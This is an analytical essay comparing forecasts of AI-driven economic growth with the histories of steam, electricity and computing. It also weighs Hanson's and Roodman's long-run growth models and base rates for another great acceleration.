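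In the fastest scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2% a year in 2020, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The US economy has not followed this path so far, growing only 2.1% in 2025. Even if machines everywhere started improving that fast now, these dates would be several years later.

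The "business as usual" forecast for the next few decades has barely changed between versions, but the forecasts for the distant future and the fast scenario are sensitive to the details of the model. Version 0.3, from January 2026, put the gain in income at 4% by 2040 and 19% by 2060. Slides that Jones and Tonetti presented the same month used an elasticity of 0.5 rather than 0.3, and growth in their baseline eventually exploded, which it does not do in version 0.4. In slides by Jones from May 2026, growth in the fastest scenario, "Moore's Law Everywhere", reaches 13.0% around 2040, compared with just under 10% in version 0.4.

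Jones still expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. In his essay, he also points out that weak links may delay AI's benefits but bring its dangers sooner, because damage to a single link can be enough to break a chain.

### Acemoglu's smaller estimate

Daron Acemoglu, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), arrived at an even lower figure. As Jones and Tonetti report it, he expected AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over the next decade. His approach multiplies three quantities:

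productivity gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating × average cost saving

A task is *exposed* if AI could do it or help with it. Some exposed tasks are still not worth automating because setting up the system would cost more than it saved. For the rest, the gain depends on how much AI saves on the tasks and on their share of total costs. A firm that saves 10% on tasks that make up 5% of its costs can produce the same output with 0.5% fewer inputs.

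An example with round numbers shows why the estimate is so small. Suppose AI could affect tasks that make up 20% of costs, a quarter of those are worth automating within ten years, and automating them saves 15% on average. The gain is 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.15, or 0.75% over the decade, which is less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

Acemoglu's estimate is small because, in his calculation, AI changes only 5% of tasks and makes those only a little cheaper. Weak links play almost no part. Evidence that AI can do more kinds of work therefore weakens his estimate more than Jones and Tonetti's. They can assume AI has unlimited productivity on a third of the economy and still get a modest gain.

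Recent evidence has mainly changed estimates of the first quantity, since AI systems can now complete much longer tasks than they could in 2024. The evidence on cost savings is patchier. The gains that technical workers reported in METR's survey equate to 29% to 50% less time for a given piece of work, but their work suits AI unusually well. As for the share worth automating, most executives in the survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues had seen no effect on their firm's productivity.

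Tripling the exposed share to 60%, with nothing else changed, would raise the gain in the example to only about 0.2 points a year. Doubling all three quantities would raise it to about 0.6 points. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's data in 2024 and arrived at 0.7 points. That would be a large improvement on the productivity growth of recent decades, but far short of explosive growth. This method could hardly yield a forecast of explosive growth, because it counts savings on existing tasks and leaves out any effect of AI on research.

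### Two replies

Two critics have challenged Jones and Tonetti's assumptions. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) responds to the January version of their paper. He accepts it as an account of past growth, but thinks a model fitted to more than 40 years of data misses what the last three to five years have shown about AI.

In the model, new ideas improve machines at every task according to a fixed pattern, but Coey argues that companies would have strong reasons to aim their research at whichever tasks were holding them back. This is plausible, but firms have always had most to gain from automating their most expensive work, and Jones and Tonetti assume that they tend to automate this work first. The measured rate of 1.7% a year already includes the results of that effort. Targeting research in this way would lead to faster growth only if AI made research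 on the hardest tasks more successful than it used to be.

He also proposes adding "digital workers" to the model, alongside people and machines. Machines in the model can already replace people completely at any task they can do, so this addition would change little unless digital workers can do tasks that machines cannot yet do. If they can do all of those tasks, the result is full automation, a case Jones and Tonetti already include.

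Coey has a stronger objection, which is that people and machines never work on the same task in the model, so better computers don't improve a person's performance at the tasks people still do. Yet many people use AI as a helper, and a nurse or electrician with good AI advice might do more in an hour. People in the model improve by an assumed 0.5% a year, and that rate sets long-run growth if some tasks always need people. If AI raised it to 3%, growth in that case would settle near 3%, which would make a large difference to living standards but would not be explosive.

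Coey's remaining objections are that the model does not separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so it cannot represent AI improving itself, and that AI might make research more productive. He admits that suggesting such changes is far easier than building a model that includes them. He gives reasons why growth might be faster than Jones and Tonetti expect but does not show how much faster.

A July 2026 post on the blog Bayesian Investor forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. The main disagreement is over when robots will match a typical person at general physical work. The blogger expects this around the end of this decade, and estimates that Jones's slower scenario puts it in the 2040s or later.

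Jones and Tonetti list tasks they think people will still be doing for several decades, including caring for a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. The blog's author predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at any of these tasks that growth requires. The paper's data end between 2017 and 2023, so they could not show a recent break in the trend.

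That is a fair criticism of the data, but the break from the past trend would have to be very large. By Jones and Tonetti's measure, people still did 19% of tasks in 2023. To reach 1% by 2030, that share would have to shrink by about a third every year. It has shrunk by 1.7% a year since 1950, and by about 4% a year even in the computer industry. The author's main evidence for such a break is METR's finding that AI systems can complete ever longer tasks. Those are mostly software tasks, and the author asserts without measurement that the trend extends to physical work.

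The post also objects that Jones and Tonetti assume a fixed set of tasks. Allowing new tasks could either speed up growth or slow it down. Jones and Tonetti treat a new invention as a better way of doing an old task, and warn that adding entirely new tasks to their model could lower output, because each would be another task the economy could not do without. If people wanted new services that only other people could provide, human work would remain a weak link for longer.

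The author argues that the elasticity no longer matters once human labour is not the weak link, but this is true only if nothing else is scarce. In the same post, the author expects limits such as energy to hold back growth after 2030. How much they do will depend on how easily other inputs can replace energy. The author also says that putting these assumptions into Jones's model should produce growth as fast as the blog's forecast, but does not report trying this.

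Jones and Tonetti's model produces explosive growth once machines can do every task, and the blog's author accepts that growth would be slow as long as essential work needed people. Their dispute is therefore mainly about when AI and robots will be able to do the last fifth of the work, whereas the experts surveyed by Karger and colleagues differ mostly over what capable AI would do to the economy. Jones and Tonetti's model also assumes that firms switch to machines as soon as these are cheaper, so slow adoption could delay the gains further.

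## The case that new technologies spread slowly: steam, electricity and computers

Steam engines, electric motors and computers all took decades to raise productivity noticeably, because firms needed time to improve them, pay for them and reorganise around them. Some researchers expect AI to follow the same course, however fast the technology improves.

The best-known version of this case comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, who set it out in an essay and a newsletter, both called *AI as Normal Technology*. The 2025 essay argued that transformative economic effects "will be slow (on the timescale of decades)" (quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*). Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and write that calling AI normal "is not to understate its impact" (excerpted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

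### From a better model to a richer economy

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from invention to economic effect into four stages. Developers build a more capable model, then turn it into useful products. People learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Each stage limits how fast the economic effect can arrive, and a better model directly eases only the first limit.

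Their later guide in AI as Normal Technology gives examples of delays after the first stage. Hardly anyone was using ChatGPT's "thinking" models almost a year after OpenAI first released them. Use rose sharply once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, so the obstacle had been the product's design. Air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not replacing it, because of institutional obstacles that a better computer would not remove.

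They conclude that a new model, whether a disappointment or a breakthrough, should not change anyone's mind about their view. They don't expect AI that improves itself to overturn it either, because many of the limits lie outside the system. If an AI designed a better successor, customers would still have to be willing to rely on it and regulators willing to allow it.

This makes their view hard to test. *AI 2027* describes a scenario of very rapid change. When its authors asked what the world would look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that it would be much like 2025. They decline to describe 2035 or 2045. Their claim does not rest on what AI can do, and there is little data yet on its wider effects, so most of the support has to come from earlier technologies.

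Their more recent work is about turning models into products. In a paper with other researchers, they propose that developers of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). The difference matters most in long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a hundred steps without error only 37% of the time, so a company using it still has to pay someone to check the work.

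### What three earlier technologies added to growth

The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated how much steam, electricity and computing each added to growth. His method, called growth accounting, adds the effect of having more of the new equipment to the effect of producing it, or its services, more efficiently:

contribution = equipment's share of income × growth of equipment per worker + industry's share of output × growth of its total factor productivity

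British railways, for example, added 0.26 percentage points a year to the growth of labour productivity between 1850 and 1870. Railway capital per worker grew by 5.9% a year, and multiplying this by railway profits' share of GDP, 2.1%, gives 0.12 points. Railways' total factor productivity grew by 3.5% a year, and multiplying this by their output as a share of GDP, 4.0%, gives the other 0.14. Factory steam engines added 0.12 points and steamships 0.03, which brings the total for steam to 0.41 points a year.

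The steam figures below come from *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2004), and the rest come from *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001).

| Technology and country | Starting point | When productivity visibly rose | Early contribution, points a year | Largest contribution, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1769, James Watt's patent | About 1850 | 0.01–0.02 (1760–1830) | 0.41 (1850–70) |
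| Electricity, United States | 1882, first large central power station | About 1920 | About 0.35 (1899–1919) | 0.98 (1919–29) |
| Computing and communications, United States | 1971, first commercial microprocessor | About 1996 | 0.69 (1974–90) | 1.86 (1996–2000) |

The delay shrinks from about 80 years for steam to 40 for electricity and 25 for computing. If the pattern continued, AI would take perhaps a decade or two. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025), an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, suggests that AI's effect may come sooner than those of earlier technologies if computing is the guide. But the trend depends on the starting dates. Large computers were already in use in the early 1950s, and counting from then makes computing's delay slightly longer than electricity's.

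How much each technology added to growth is better evidence than the trend in the delays. For AI to lift growth from 2% to 30%, it would have to add about fifteen times as much each year as computing did at its peak. In growth accounting, even a very fast-growing input adds little to the economy's growth unless it earns a large share of income. Computer hardware grew by 36% a year in the late 1990s but earned only 1.8% of income, so it added about 0.65 percentage points to annual growth.

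In 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Crafts thinks the real puzzle is why economists expected so much so soon. Even before 1995, computing was adding more to growth than steam ever had, and about as much as electricity had in its first decades.

The estimates for steam and computing leave out *spillovers*, the gains in other industries that nobody pays the equipment's makers for. Crafts puts an upper limit of about 0.2 points a year on steam's spillovers before 1860, too little to change the ranking. American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, which raises computing's contribution by a little under 0.2 points compared with older methods. The figures also overstate how much each technology sped up growth. If nobody had built railways, for example, investors would have put their money into something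 else that also raised output.

### Steam had to get better first

Watt's engine was a large improvement, but steam power was still expensive. Crafts reports that steam provided only as much power as water in Britain in 1830, when steam engines were about 1.5% of the capital stock. In a typical textile mill, a unit of steam power cost the same in 1830 as in 1800. High-pressure engines, which needed much stronger boilers, cut the cost by about 60% between 1830 and 1870.

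The same improvement made long voyages by steamship worthwhile. Early steamships needed so much coal that it took up the space meant for cargo. Ships in the early 1850s used half as much coal for the same power as ships in the 1830s, and by 1914 ships used about an eighth as much. Even so, mining and cotton still accounted for almost half of all steam power in 1870, while farming and most services hardly used it.

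Steam therefore spread slowly largely because steam engines improved slowly. AI models improve much faster, so electricity is a closer comparison. Factories could buy good electric motors long before they benefited much from them.

### Factories that had to be rebuilt

In a factory run on steam or water, one large engine turned long shafts, usually fixed overhead, and belts carried the motion to each machine. Machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them, and a repair in one department could stop the whole plant. The building needed strong walls to hold up the equipment.

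Electric motors provided less than 5% of the power driving American factory machinery in 1899 and took about two decades to reach half, according to David (1990). Many of the first factories to electrify kept most of the old system and used electric motors to turn shorter shafts, each driving a group of machines. This arrangement was called *group drive*.

The large gains came from *unit drive*, in which every machine had its own motor. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes how this let firms build lighter, single-storey factories and arrange machines in the order of the work. Materials moved through the factory faster, and workers could rearrange one section without stopping the rest. Electricity also saved energy, but in *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) considers this less important than the extra output from the same capital and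 labour.

Mill owners had a sound reason to delay switching to electricity. Suppose an old mill costs $100,000 a year to run, while a new electric one would cost $400,000 to build and $80,000 a year to run. If interest and wear come to 10% of the building cost each year, the new mill costs $120,000 a year in total, so the owner saves money by keeping the old one, whose building cost is already spent. Once the old mill has to be replaced, another mill of the old design, also costing $400,000 to build, would cost $140,000 a year in total, $20,000 more than the electric one.

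Electricity prices fell in real terms after 1914, and firms built many new plants in the 1920s. Total factor productivity in manufacturing, which had grown by less than 1% a year for three decades, grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries. David and Wright take this as a sign of a common cause throughout manufacturing rather than a few lucky inventions.

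Changes in the labor market were another common cause, alongside electricity. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages rose by 50% to 70% relative to prices within a decade. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright think these changes and the new factories reinforced each other.

Electricity's 0.98 points in the table are less certain than they look. About 0.7 of them are spillovers from unit drive, which Crafts estimated from David and Wright's comparison of industries that adopted it to different degrees. Without the spillovers, electricity would have contributed only about 0.3 points in the 1920s. The estimate supports the idea that reorganisation mattered more than the motors themselves, but most of it depends on that one statistical comparison.

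### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising a business takes work that national statistics mostly leave out. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argued in 2021 that a general purpose technology may need large unmeasured investments of this kind before measured gains appear (summarised in Ruan, 2026, *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*). They called this pattern the *productivity J-curve* because measured productivity first dips or stalls and then climbs.

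A hypothetical firm has 100 employees who produce goods worth $10 million a year. It assigns five of them to redesign its work around AI, and production drops to $9.5 million. Measured productivity falls by 5%, even though the firm has also produced a better way of working. The next year the five return to their usual jobs, and the new methods raise production to $11 million. Measured productivity rises by 16%. If the redesign was worth the $0.5 million of lost production, true output stayed at $10 million during the redesign and then rose by only 10%. The statistics therefore understate productivity growth at first and overstate it later.

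The J-curve is one reason slow productivity growth today is compatible with either side of the dispute. At first, a firm that wastes money on a reorganisation has the same poor productivity figures as one that reorganises well.

The J-curve might hide a few tenths of a percentage point of growth each year, but it could not hide explosive growth that had already begun. Suppose true output grew by 7% a year for five years while the statistics showed 2%. By the fifth year, uncounted investment would have to be about a fifth of everything the economy produced. Firms could hardly devote that much effort to reorganisation without anyone noticing.

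### Quick to adopt, slow to pay

Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, found that steam, electricity and computers all had large effects after a delay. According to the University of Sussex's *AI’s emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers*, he attributes the delay to three causes: the technology improves gradually, equipment gets cheaper slowly, and firms need time to reorganise.

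The first two causes apply much less to AI than they did to steam. AI models improve quickly, and an office worker can use one on a computer the firm already owns, whereas a factory owner in 1800 had to buy an engine. Robots are more like steam engines, since someone has to build and pay for each one. Firms still have to reorganise in both cases, so one would expect people to take up AI quickly but firms to benefit slowly.

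Early evidence fits this. Ruan cites a 2025 study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard that found rapid adoption of chatbots but only small effects on earnings and recorded working hours. Other studies in Ruan's review found gains on particular tasks, such as professional writing and customer support, especially for less skilled or less experienced people. Such gains rarely show up in a whole firm's results, according to the survey of executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues.

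Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code as before, but a large gain in writing code can produce a much smaller gain in finished work. If writing code takes 30% of the time on a project and AI makes that part eight times faster, the project takes 74% as long as before, because people still have to decide what to build, check it and persuade customers to use it.

This is the weak-link problem inside a single firm. It is unclear whether the other 70% can be reorganised, as factories were in the 1920s. If it can, firms that redesign their work should gain more than firms that only give staff an AI tool. If both kinds of firm continue to see small gains, the J-curve will become a less convincing explanation.

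Anthropic reports rapid automation in its own research, which shows how quickly AI can spread where few barriers exist. But the company's staff know the technology better than almost anyone, and it had no old equipment to protect. Hospitals and banks have neither advantage, and much more of the economy resembles them than resembles Anthropic.

### Technology that could install itself

Steam and electricity spread slowly partly because people had to redesign mills and factories around them. An AI system might do the equivalent work itself, by connecting to a firm's records, writing new procedures and training the staff. Better models would then speed up the later stages of adoption as well as the first. This possibility is the most serious challenge to the comparison with steam and electricity.

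When machines replaced muscle power, people moved to work that needed their brains. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks what they would move to if machines replaced their brains too. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, accepts that general purpose technologies usually transform societies very gradually, but argues that if AI replaced human labour in most areas, the closest comparisons would be the beginning of farming and the Industrial Revolution.

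How much time AI could save depends on what caused the delay. If computing's 25 years had all been work, and AI could do 90% of it almost instantly, the delay would shrink to two and a half years. But much of electricity's delay came from owners waiting until their old factories were no longer worth running, and AI would not make sound buildings wear out sooner. It could shorten such a wait only by making the new way of working so much cheaper that owners scrapped equipment early, or by helping new firms drive the old ones out of business.

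Faster installation alone would also not produce explosive growth. By Crafts's figures, computing added a total of roughly 25 percentage points to American growth between 1974 and 2000. If the same gains had come within five years, they would have added about 5 points a year, which is very high by past standards but far below 30%. For the reply to Narayanan and Kapoor to hold, AI must therefore have a much larger total effect than computing, as well as a faster one.

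Some evidence on whether AI can help install itself could arrive fairly soon. According to AI as Normal Technology, OpenAI currently sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help them use AI. If such projects need fewer people and fewer months with each generation of models, for customers of similar size and difficulty, AI is taking over part of the installation. If they take just as long while the models improve, the obstacles are probably outside the technology, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe. Productivity figures by industry would also help, since a gain confined to software would be very different from the 1920s, when productivity growth sped up in almost every branch of manufacturing.

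To test their view, Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into a warning system that detects when agents become capable enough to transform a particular field. They accept that crossing such thresholds would put much more strain on their claims about other barriers. If AI agents could do most of the work in a field and its output still grew slowly for years, that would be far better evidence for their view than the history of the electric motor.

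## Whether growth has ever sped up this much

Steam, electricity and computers each changed how people worked, yet income per person in the United States kept growing at close to 2% a year. That record contains no acceleration like the one in the highest AI forecasts. Over thousands of years, however, growth in world output has risen from almost nothing to several per cent a year. The US record suggests that growth will stay steady, while the longer one suggests that it could speed up again, and people on each side of the dispute tend to start from the record that supports their view.

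### The last 150 years and the last 12,000

The steady American trend is the best historical evidence against explosive growth. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) puts growth in US income per person at 1.7% a year since 1820, enough to multiply income by 29 in two centuries. Davidson's full report for Open Philanthropy gives about 2% a year for the leading economies since 1900, with no sign of acceleration and perhaps a recent slowdown. If AI resembles the technologies that arrived in those years, the obvious forecast is continued growth of about 2% a year.

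The earlier technologies may still have been important, since growth might have faded without them as the gains from older inventions ran out. AI could likewise be very valuable even if it only keeps growth at 2%.

Some economists think even constant 2% growth is too optimistic. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that total factor productivity rises by similar amounts each year rather than by similar percentages. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows by 2% at first but by only 1% once it reaches 200.

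The trend is weaker evidence because nobody has a good explanation for it. Roodman points out that standard growth models produce steady growth only because economists assume that some input, such as technology, improves at a steady rate. Income per person in the United States kept growing at much the same pace even as population growth, one possible cause, fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. Without knowing what keeps growth near 2%, economists can't easily say what would end the pattern.

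Roodman also assembled estimates of world output, in 1990 dollars, going back to before 10,000 BCE. They imply the following growth rates.

| Period | World output at the end, $ billion | Growth per year | Years to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 2 | 0.005% | 15,000 |
| 5000 BCE–1 CE | 78 | 0.07% | 950 |
| 1–1000 | 120 | 0.04% | 1,600 |
| 1000–1500 | 274 | 0.17% | 420 |
| 1500–1700 | 397 | 0.19% | 370 |
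| 1700–1820 | 741 | 0.5% | 130 |
| 1820–1870 | 1,128 | 0.8% | 82 |
| 1870–1913 | 2,767 | 2.1% | 33 |
| 1913–1950 | 5,318 | 1.8% | 39 |
| 1950–1973 | 16,009 | 4.9% | 14 |
| 1973–2019 | 73,640 | 3.4% | 21 |

World economic growth rose almost tenfold between the eighteenth century and the decades after 1950. That is proportionally about as large as a rise from 3% to 30%, so growth has sped up this much before, though no period in the table comes close to 30%. The change took roughly 200 years, and part of it came from faster population growth and from poorer countries catching up.

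### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson reads the long record as a few eras of steady growth, each much faster than the one before. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, calls the eras hunting, farming and industry. In its simplest form, his model adds them together:

*Y* = *a*₁ · 2^(*t*/*T*₁) + *a*₂ · 2^(*t*/*T*₂) + *a*₃ · 2^(*t*/*T*₃) + …

Here *Y* is world output, *t* is time, each *a* is the starting size of one mode and each *T* is that mode's doubling time. A fast mode can go unnoticed for a long time. If it starts at 1% of output and doubles every 15 years, it takes about a century to match an old economy that is hardly growing.

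The simple sum fits history well only with a fourth term, a mode that doubles every 58 years and has no obvious meaning. In a revision from May 2000, Hanson preferred a formula that lets one mode replace another either abruptly or gradually:

*Y* = (*x*^*c* + *y*^*c*)^(1/*c*)

where *x* and *y* are the old and new modes. At *c* = 1 this is the simple sum, a larger *c* makes the change more sudden, and a *c* near zero makes it very slow. The best fit has an abrupt shift to farming and a slow one to industry. Output doubles every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years once industry has fully taken over.

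The economy therefore grew about 250 times faster under farming than under hunting, and about 140 times faster under industry than under farming. If another mode speeds up growth by a similar factor, world output would double about every two weeks and grow 67-million-fold in a year. That is far more than the AI forecasters in this dispute have suggested.

Hanson's extrapolation changed greatly with his choice of data and formula. In June 1998, in a mailing-list post titled *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he expected output in the next growth mode to double in between one month and four years. He had shortened that estimate to weeks by May 2000 and to days by December. In the final version, Hanson says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" such a mode within a century.

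Some of the model's dates have already passed. Hanson estimated when the next growth mode would begin by assuming that industry would first multiply output by as much as an earlier mode had. Depending on which earlier mode and formula he used, the estimate was 1963, 1976, 1996, 2032 or 2066. With a different measure of a mode's length, his preferred formula gave 2067 and 2075 instead.

The preferred formula also overestimates recent growth. In the formula, industry overtakes the older mode in 2020, when growth should be halfway between the two modes' rates, or about 5.7% a year. Roodman's figures show that world output grew by 3.6% a year between 2010 and 2019. Hanson's data include an allowance for better products of roughly 0.7 percentage points a year, but adding this to Roodman's figure still leaves it more than one percentage point below the formula's rate.

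In one test, which used only data up to 1900, the simple sum predicted later growth better than the preferred formula did. World output grew 37-fold by 2000 in Hanson's data, compared with predictions of 35-fold from the simple sum and 22-fold from the preferred formula.

### Roodman's curve

David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, treated the whole record as one process in which a larger economy tends to grow faster. The core of his model is

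growth rate of *Y* = *s* · *Y*^*B*

where *s* is a constant. If *B* is zero, growth is steady. If *B* is above zero, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, for example because more people have more ideas that everyone can use. Roodman's preferred estimate of *B* is 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. The full model also includes a constant term and random shocks, so that a plague or an early invention can change the course of later centuries.

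When *B* is positive, output in the core equation becomes infinite after 1/(*B* · *g*) years, where *g* is the present growth rate. Roodman's median date for this is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Growth would pass 30% a year about seven years before that date. In his model, the chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69, which is meaningful only if the model is exactly right.

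There is good evidence that the world economy is not on track to reach infinite output in 2047, the date Roodman's model projects. To be on track, output would need to have been growing by almost 7% a year already in 2019, but it grew by 2.9% that year. Putting that rate into the model's core equation moves the date to about 2083. Roodman's date is earlier because the equation calculates growth from the size of the economy, not from its recent growth rate.

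Roodman himself tested for such failures by fitting the model to the data before each date and checking how likely it made the next figure. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulated histories, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also surprisingly high. All four figures since 1990 were lower than the model predicted. If the model were right, its errors would be scattered at random. The pattern of high figures and then low ones suggests that industrialization happened more abruptly than the curve allows, and that growth has since stopped accelerating.

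Projections from similar curves have been wrong before. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues projected that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, as Roodman recounts in an article for Open Philanthropy. His own method gives a median explosion date of 2022 when applied to another economist's output data, and 2175 when applied to population. When it is applied to output per person, the typical simulated history explodes by 6600 BCE.

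Roodman takes the projection of infinite output as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, not as a literal forecast. He thinks the economy could collapse as well as take off. In one simulation that included natural resources depleted by economic activity, output shot upward and then fell to zero. The curve is some evidence that 2% growth need not last, but poor evidence for any particular date.

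### How far the ancient figures can be trusted

Both models depend on estimates for periods when hardly anyone kept records. Roodman uses error margins of 100% for 10,000 BCE, 75% for the year 1 and 25% for 1700. He assumes that people in 10,000 BCE lived on the equivalent of $400 a year, a common estimate of bare subsistence, so most of the early growth in output is estimated population growth. The population figures' compilers half-jokingly acknowledged that a few of them were guesses.

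Garfinkel (2020), in *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, examined the claim that growth rose steadily with the size of the economy from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century. In the discussion below his post, he reported that fitting an equation like Roodman's to population data up to 1700 gave an exponent between about −0.2 and 0.5. Because that range includes zero, the preindustrial data do not clearly show acceleration. They don't rule it out either, because the top of the range is close to Roodman's 0.55.

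Another participant replied that growth must have been slower in the distant past. If output grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by 13,000, and no plausible error in the data is that large. But he conceded that the calculation is sensitive to the estimate for the year 1. If output only doubled from then to 1500, the same rate would imply 100-fold growth over the previous 10,000 years. Roodman's figures show 49-fold growth, which is not very different given the margins of error.

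Roodman tested the effect of data errors by shifting the estimates up or down by their margins of error. His median date moved only to 2043 or 2050. However, he shifted all the figures in the same direction at once, so the test shows little about the effect of errors in only one or two important figures.

Everyone in the exchange agrees that the world economy grows much faster now than it did in 1500, but they disagree about whether growth rose gradually or in a few jumps. Garfinkel considers jumps at least as plausible, since farming and industrial societies differed in so many ways. If growth did come in jumps, another acceleration would require a new cause, not just a larger economy. Roodman accepts that growth may have come in jumps, but points out that this does not rule out an explosion. If each growth mode in Hanson's model were followed by another that came sooner and grew faster,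 that model would lead to a singularity too.

### The fastest growth of whole countries

Better data exist for countries that grew quickly in the twentieth century. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) lists several such episodes. The annual rates below are calculated from its totals.

| Episode | Period | Output multiplied by | Average growth per year |
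|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1945–1970 | 10 | 9.6% |
| South Korea | 1960–1990 | 13 | 8.9% |
| Singapore | 1965–1990 | 8 | 8.7% |
| Taiwan | 1960–1990 | 10 | 8.0% |
| China | 1990–2020 | 10 | 8.0% |
| United States, computing boom | 1995–2005 | 1.5 | 4.1% |
| Britain, first industrial revolution | 1760–1840 | 1.7 | 0.7% |

Wachter and Wachter label these figures output per person, but some look more like total output. The American figure, for example, is twice the long-run trend in income per person. If the Asian figures are total output, they overstate how fast living standards rose, though they are closer to the measure used to define explosive growth.

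The fastest-growing large economies have sustained growth of 8% to 10% a year for about a generation. Growth of 30% a year for 25 years would multiply output by about 700, compared with 8 to 13 in these countries.

Countries such as South Korea and Japan could grow so fast because richer countries had already invented most of what they needed. A South Korean firm in 1960 could buy foreign machines and learn methods that had taken others decades to develop. If the richest country grows at 2% a year, a country that starts with a tenth of its income must grow by about 10% a year to catch up in thirty years. After that it has nothing left to copy, and its growth drops to 2% unless it can invent faster than the leader did. Japan's rapid growth ended in much this way.

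Britain had nobody to copy when it industrialised, and on these figures its output grew by only 0.7% a year. The world as a whole has nobody to copy either. For AI to bring explosive growth, it would have to produce new methods at least as fast as countries that were catching up adopted existing ones.

Catch-up growth shows how fast people can build factories, train workers and move them out of farming when the knowledge already exists. If AI suddenly provided a large stock of new designs but people still did most of the work, East Asia's growth of 8% to 10% a year would be a reasonable guide to how fast an economy could grow. No country has tried using AI that also did the work, but it might remove that limit.

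Growth has been faster still for short periods. The US economy grew by more than 15% a year from 1941 to 1943, partly because the Depression had left workers and factories idle. Much of the extra output was weapons, and production fell after the war. Guyana, with fewer than a million people, grew by more than 60% in 2022 as new offshore oil fields started production. Foreign companies supplied the technology and foreign customers bought the oil. A small country can grow this way for several years, but the world as a whole can't, because it has no outside suppliers or customers.

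### Counting accelerations

These records allow a rough estimate of the probability that another great acceleration will begin in the next 30 years, assuming that farming and industry are the only two since 10,000 BCE.

If we count by calendar year, there have been two accelerations in about 12,000 years, or one every 6,000. At that rate, the chance of another in the next 30 years is about 30/6,000, or 0.5%.

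Counting by doublings of output gives a very different answer, about a 15% chance of at least one acceleration in the next 30 years. World output grew from $1.6 billion to $73,640 billion over the same period, which is 15.5 doublings, so the two accelerations work out to 2/15.5, or 0.13, per doubling. If the world economy grows by 3% a year, it will double 1.28 times in the next 30 years. The expected number of accelerations is then 0.13 × 1.28, or about 0.165, and the chance of at least one is 1 − *e*^(−0.165).

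A third count uses the American trend. There have been five full 30-year periods since 1870, and none brought a lasting acceleration. The simple base rate is therefore zero. Laplace's rule gives 1/(5 + 2), or 14%, which is above zero only because the rule adds an imaginary success to the record.

| Reference class | Accelerations | Chance of another beginning within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar years since 10,000 BCE | 2 in 12,000 | 0.5% |
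| Doublings of world output since 10,000 BCE | 2 in 15.5 | 15% |
| 30-year periods in the United States since 1870 | 0 in 5 | 0%, or 14% by Laplace's rule |

The first two rows use the same history and the same two events, but one chance is thirty times the other. The gap comes entirely from the unit of counting, because the economy now doubles in a few decades but once took thousands of years to double.

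None of these figures is the chance of 30% growth within 30 years, because an acceleration has to begin and then takes time. World output doubled about four times while industrialization raised its growth rate almost tenfold. If growth rose from 3% to 30% over the next four doublings, by the same factor with each doubling, it would take about 37 years. To reach 30% sooner, growth would have to rise more per doubling than it did during industrialization.

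The chance of an acceleration also depends on how it is defined. Philippon's *Additive Growth* (2023) finds that yearly gains in productivity became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. If such increases continue at the same rate, three in about 400 years, the chance of another within 30 years is roughly one in five. But income growth in the leading economies has stayed near 2% since the last increase, so this is the chance of a much smaller change than the AI forecasts describe.

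### Choosing a class without choosing the answer

One way to choose between measuring eras in years and in doublings of output is to see which makes the past look more regular. In Hanson's preferred fit, hunting lasted almost two million years and farming about 7,000, but output doubled roughly nine times during hunting and eight times during farming. Hanson suggests this may be because a larger economy makes more attempts at finding a new way to grow. Both points favour doublings. But two eras are a tiny sample, and by Hanson's count industry had already added more than nine doublings by 2000 without a new era following it.

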